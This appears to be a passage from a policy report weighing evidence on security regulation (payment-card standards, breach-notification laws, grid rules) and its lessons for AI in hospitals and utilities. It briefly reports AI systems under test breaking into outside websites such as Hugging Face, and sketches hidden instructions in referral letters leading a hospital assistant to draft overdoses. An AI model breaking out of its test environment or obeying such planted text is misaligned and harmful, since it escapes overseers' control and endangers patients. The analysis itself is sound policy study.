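A survey described by Dark Reading found that 63% of compliant organisations had suffered no more than one data breach, compared with 22% of non-compliant ones. But compliant organisations may also have larger budgets and better staff, which would protect them anyway. Imperva, which sells security products, was involved in the study, and 88% of respondents did not agree that compliance reduced breaches.

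Many businesses don't comply with the standard. The share of assessed organisations that met every requirement rose from 11% in 2012 to 55% in 2016. Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) reports that it then fell to 27.9%. It was 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023, though Park and Hastings treat the last figure as a temporary dip while companies prepared for a new version of the standard. Nearly half of the companies that pass an assessment fall out of compliance within a year. Park and Hastings partly blame the enforcement system, because a bank that penalises a shop may lose it as a customer. They recommend an independent supervisor and public disclosure of who complies.

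### Breach-notification laws

Researchers have measured the effects of breach-notification laws more carefully. These laws require an organisation to tell people when their personal information is lost or stolen. US states adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

Kesari (2024) gives a simple example of the method. In Colorado, which adopted a law, reports of identity theft fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people between 2006 and 2007. In New Mexico, which had no law, they rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend, the law prevented 3.5 + 4.5 = 8 reports per 100,000 people.

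Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, applied a more elaborate version of this comparison to all 50 states from 2002 to 2009. They used consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission and allowed for lasting differences between states and for national changes over time. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated 5.7%.

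The 6.1% reduction applies only to identity theft caused by breaches. If breaches cause 35% of identity theft, the highest share the paper cites, the laws reduced total identity theft by about 2%. The estimate also relies on victims reporting the crime, and many victims don't know how a thief got their details.

Kesari's later analysis compared each state with a weighted average of other states whose past figures closely matched its own. It also separated the effects of different provisions.

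| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| A state's first notification law | −5.6% |
| The organisation must also notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| The organisation must also notify credit-reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| The law sets a deadline for notification | −9.3% |
| Consumers have an explicit right to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches the organisation considers low-risk | +4.9% |

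These averages combine very different results across states. For example, reports rose in Maryland, Louisiana and South Carolina after those states gave consumers a right to sue. A national company may also improve its security everywhere because of one state's law, which would make the law look less effective than it was. The increase in the last row is hard to explain, and Kesari found little evidence that people reported more identity theft because they received more notices.

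Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no systematic evidence that the laws reduced breaches, although other researchers using a similar method have found a significant fall. Romanosky and colleagues point out that many breaches enter the statistics only once a law forces companies to disclose them. A real fall could therefore look like no change, or even a rise.

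The laws could also reduce identity theft without making companies more secure, because people who receive a notice can cancel a card or freeze their credit. Companies may have little financial reason to improve. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no loss of revenue at 302 stores after a breach became public. If most of the benefit comes from what consumers do, it will carry over poorly to critical uses of AI, since a patient cannot cancel a wrong dose after receiving it.

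### Networks, power grids and medical devices

Park and Hastings also compared PCI DSS with three laws. They gave PCI DSS a "success rate" of 32%, compared with 70% for NIS2, the EU's network-security directive; 87% for GDPR, the EU's data-protection law; and 92% for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. They concluded that stronger enforcement goes with better compliance.

The figures don't support that conclusion. The 70% for NIS2 is a projection that 19 of the 27 EU countries would have written the directive into national law by the end of 2025, so it is a share of governments, not of hospitals or power companies. The HIPAA figure starts from about 22 penalties among 2.5 to 3 million organisations. Park and Hastings multiplied that rate by 10,000 and subtracted the result from one. By this method, a regulator that never penalised anybody would score 100%. Multiplying by 1,000 would have given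 99%, and by 100,000 between 12% and 27%.

The cybersecurity standards for the US high-voltage grid have stronger enforcement. They require operators to check for new security patches at least every 35 days, among other things. In 2019 the grid's standards body, NERC, fined one company $10 million for 127 violations. Inspectors clearly found lapses that the company had not fixed, but we can't tell from this how many blackouts the standards have prevented. Cyberattacks that cut off power are rare, and because the standards cover the whole high-voltage grid, there is no similar group of operators outside them to use as a comparison.

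Since 2023, US law has required makers of new internet-connected medical devices to give regulators a plan for fixing security flaws and a list of the devices' software components. Hospitals keep some devices for a decade or more, so many now in use are older than the rule. Any effect on patients will take years to appear and will be hard to separate from other improvements.

### What carries over to AI

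The evidence modestly supports the fifth premise. Some disclosure rules probably reduced one kind of harm by a few per cent, and basic security controls probably help the businesses that keep them working. Whether an effect of that size justifies a rule depends on how much damage the attacks do and how much the rule costs. Suppose attacks on one critical use cost the public an average of $10 million a year. A rule that cut this by 6% would save $600,000 a year, so it would be worthwhile at a yearly cost of $200,000 but not at $1 million.

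Kesari's figures suggest that telling a regulator matters as well as telling the public. The same is probably true for AI, since a regulator that hears from several hospitals can spot an attack that looks like a single error at each of them. The weakness of PCI enforcement also applies to AI. An AI developer that pays its own assessor, or a hospital inspected by its supplier, would have the same conflict of interest as a shop and its bank.

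There is less reason to be confident that security controls will work for AI systems than for card payments. Properly encrypted card numbers are useless to a thief who lacks the key, but no equivalent measure protects a language model against every hidden instruction. AI systems also change too quickly for annual assessments to keep up. If a supplier replaces its model every two months, the version certified in a yearly test is in use for only two months of the year.

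Governments could collect better evidence as they introduce AI rules. A health service could apply a new rule to a randomly chosen half of its regions a year before the rest, and give every hospital the same unannounced test with planted errors. If hospitals under the rule caught 80% of the errors and the others caught 60%, the rule would be the most likely reason. Counting real attacks would be less informative because there are few of them and hospitals miss some.

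### Objections to compulsion

Companies can put so much effort into passing an inspection that they neglect security. Verizon says organisations tend to lose focus once they comply, and that an assessment typically covers only a week or two. A hospital could likewise rehearse for the inspector and let its precautions lapse afterwards. Unannounced drills would make this harder.

A list of basic precautions can still be useful when organisations neglect them. In 2026, AI systems that developers were testing broke into outside websites, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that the break-ins were avoidable. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) cites investigations showing that long-established practices, such as better monitoring and stronger isolation during tests, could have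 prevented or limited the Hugging Face incident. *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) adds that developers detected most such incidents only long afterwards. The incidents happened during developers' tests and were not attacks on a hospital's AI, but they weaken the claim that leading companies already do everything a basic rule would require.

EFF wants new legislation to address demonstrated risks and close gaps in existing law. White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* reports that members at a hearing on 2 December 2026 indicated that current legislation might already provide suitable ways to enforce AI security. A coalition letter published by ARI (2026) instead calls for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits, because voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".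 The letter is about the most advanced models, so even if Congress adopted all its proposals, hospitals and utilities would still need rules for their own systems.

A rule may also cover far too much. In *Critical Risks*, a paper for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, Mittelsteadt (2024) objects to basing AI regulation on the US definition of critical infrastructure. The official sectors include casinos, cosmetics makers and ride-sharing services. According to government documents, three of the 16 sectors account for 25%, 20% and 17.4% of the economy. Mittelsteadt argues that a law meant for power and water could end up covering most businesses, and that companies would delay investment until they knew whether it applied to them.

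The sector figures may overlap, but the objection is sound and is a good reason to define critical uses by function. Mittelsteadt still accepts that AI in critical infrastructure may warrant government action, and wants Congress to write a much shorter list of the systems people cannot do without.

The technology industry makes a related argument about side effects. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) told a Senate committee in June that a regulation on AI models would also affect how cloud companies allocate computing power and plan data centres. Flynn represents the Information Technology Industry Council, whose 80 members include leading AI developers. Most of his testimony concerns exports and investment, and he does not argue directly against compulsory security. He also asks Congress to increase funding for the federal centre that develops AI security standards. He complains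 about duplicate certification by foreign governments, but the same problem could arise at home if a hospital's AI assistant needed separate approvals from health, privacy and cybersecurity regulators.

Fixed costs fall hardest on small organisations. If compliance costs $300,000 a year, a hospital group with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.03% of it on compliance, while a rural hospital with $20 million would spend 1.5%. The small hospital might give up a useful tool or join the large group. Exempting it would leave its patients less protected, and could expose its partners if their AI agents exchange messages with the hospital's. Making the developer responsible for testing the model would help, because the developer can spread the cost over all its customers. The hospital would then pay mainly for its own permissions, logs and drills.

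In his Belfer Center paper, Comiter wrote that his proposal's drawbacks include the varying sizes of AI users and the speed of technical change. He also predicted that companies would call the rules a burden or deny that their own products were high-risk.

Safeguards can delay security improvements as well as useful new systems. Claude Opus 5, for example, resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8 in Gray Swan's general test. A hospital that had to wait six months for approval of every new model would spend those months using the less resistant one. The US medical-device regulator partly solves this problem by letting makers of AI devices get certain future changes approved in advance. A hospital regulator could similarly let hospitals switch quickly to a new model that passed an agreed set of tests and had no additional permissions.

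Security can also conflict with fairness, because the secrecy that hinders attackers also makes it harder for outsiders to check for bias. Comiter's example is software that advises courts on bail, where a defendant has a strong interest in both fairness and protection from tampering. Guariglia (2026), testifying for EFF about national security, warns that government secrecy already prevents the public and lawmakers from learning when AI models make mistakes.

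Auditors can check some aspects of a model while keeping it confidential. To find out whether bail software wrongly labels one group as dangerous more often than another, they need its recommendations and records of what the defendants later did. They can then publish the error rates for each group. This works only if the auditor is independent and the operator cannot suppress an embarrassing result.

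Finally, a certificate may make people trust a system too much. Suppose an uncertified assistant makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 medication drafts and doctors catch 80% of them, so 40 get through. If certification halves the mistakes to 100 but doctors relax and catch only half of them, 50 get through. No direct evidence shows that certificates for medical AI have this effect, though the experiments on automation bias make it plausible. A certificate could reduce the risk by naming the version and tasks that assessors tested, and hospitals could keep planting errors to see whether doctors still catch them.

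### Prescribing controls or outcomes

A rule can prescribe what a hospital must do or what it must achieve. A rule that prescribes a control might require a doctor to approve every medication order. An inspector can check this easily, but the hospital can comply even if doctors approve every order without reading it. If the rule instead prescribes an outcome, such as letting no more than two of 100 planted errors get past the staff, the hospital can choose between better screens, fewer approvals and an automatic dose limit.

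Rules that require specific controls are more likely to become outdated than rules that limit successful attacks. The 35-day patch check on the power grid makes sense for ordinary software, where a supplier can release a patch for a known flaw, but it does little about a hidden instruction that works because of how an AI model reads text. A limit on successful attacks would still make sense after the technology changed, although testers would have to keep inventing new attacks.

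Outcomes are difficult to measure when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that an error gets through less than once in 1,000 attempts, a hospital would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. The result would still apply only to the kinds of attack tested. A regulator also cannot wait for a blackout to find out that a utility missed its target.

The best law probably combines prescribed precautions with required outcomes. It can prescribe precautions that are cheap and unlikely to become outdated, such as logs, an inventory and an off switch that the nurse in charge may use. It can require outcomes that a drill can measure, such as how many urgent orders staff complete without the AI. Defences inside the model change quickly, so it makes more sense to require regular test attacks by independent testers than to prescribe a particular technique.

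### When lawsuits could do the same job

If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have reason to take precautions even without a detailed rule. In 1984, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, described when regulation is likely to work better than this kind of liability. The case for regulation is stronger when the regulator knows more about the risk than the company does, when the company could not pay for all the harm, and when victims are unlikely to sue. Shavell also considered administrative costs, which favour liability because courts get involved only after an injury, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

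The table applies his conditions to two versions of an attack. In both, somebody hides an instruction in referral letters, and a hospital's AI assistant drafts blood thinner doses that are too high.

| Condition | One large overdose that staff notice that day | 200 slight overdoses over three months |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk best? | The hospital knows the assistant's permissions, and the developer knows the model's weaknesses | A regulator may, if other hospitals have reported similar letters |
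| Can those responsible pay? | Probably, if the harm is $3 million | Perhaps not, if the harm is $600 million |
| Would victims sue? | Quite likely | Few would know that the AI was involved |

Liability works fairly well for the single large overdose. In the other case, suppose the harm totals $600 million but only one patient in ten can prove a claim, so the hospital owes $60 million and can pay only $40 million. It then has reason to take precautions as though the harm were one-fifteenth of its actual size. The attacker is most to blame, but is probably anonymous or abroad.

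Experience with data breaches suggests that the third condition is a serious problem. Kesari notes that courts are reluctant to award damages that are hard to calculate, and generally dismiss claims based on anxiety about what a thief might do later. A right to sue was also associated with a smaller fall in identity theft than a duty to notify a regulator. This is weak evidence about which works better, because different states adopted the two provisions.

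Congress has considered bills both to expand and to limit AI developers' liability. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) would make developers and deployers liable for certain harms and restrict contract terms that limit their liability. The RISE Act would protect developers of AI for high-stakes professions from civil suits if they published specified information about their systems, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Under the RISE Act, the patient in the overdose case might have a claim only against the hospital or doctor, neither of whom can repair the model.

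*Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the US privacy group EPIC, opposes another Senate proposal that would limit large technology companies' liability. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that existing law already covers most harms whatever tool caused them, and that special rules for AI discourage companies from using it where it could do the most good. This argument supports treating an overdose caused by AI like any other overdose, but it doesn't help patients who never learn what caused their injury.

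Regulation can make liability work better, and Shavell favoured using the two together. If the law requires the hospital to keep the assistant's logs, more of the 200 patients could prove their claims. A government could also offer a safe harbour, which protects companies that meet a security standard from some lawsuits. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards*, a US government report, notes that the national cybersecurity strategy recommended a safe harbour for software, but that some commenters doubted it would be appropriate for AI companies. A safe harbour would be particularly risky if its standard soon became outdated.

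### Insurance, purchasing and disclosure

An insurer could do part of a regulator's work by charging careless hospitals more or refusing to cover them until they restrict what their AI can do. To set a fair price, the insurer needs records of past losses, and few exist for attacks on AI. It also needs to avoid most customers claiming at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year and can cover them with an annual premium of about $130,000 per hospital. If all the hospitals depend on one supplier and fail together, the insurer has no claims in most years and then owes $10 billion, about 77 years of premiums.

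Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. The existence of these clauses does not show how many policies contain them, and a hospital's malpractice insurance may still cover a wrong dose. But a government that required hospitals to buy insurance as a way to enforce AI security would first have to make sure that insurers would sell it to them.

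Government purchasing conditions can take effect faster than a general law. Comiter's proposal would allow waivers where an attack would have no effect. A public health service could require security tests and logs in its next contract, and private hospitals would benefit if the supplier improved the product for all its customers. But PCI DSS also works through contracts, and its record suggests that someone other than the seller's business partner has to check compliance. Purchasing conditions also don't reach hospitals or utilities that neither sell to the government nor use the same suppliers.

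Disclosure works best when people can understand the information and act on it. Romanosky and colleagues cite research on restaurants, where publishing hygiene grades raised inspection scores and reduced food poisoning. Diners who see a poor grade can eat somewhere else. A hospital choosing an AI supplier could use a similar grade if it covered the right task and the current version of the system. A patient in an ambulance could not act on a grade, so for emergency care it would have to go to someone with the power to make the hospital improve.
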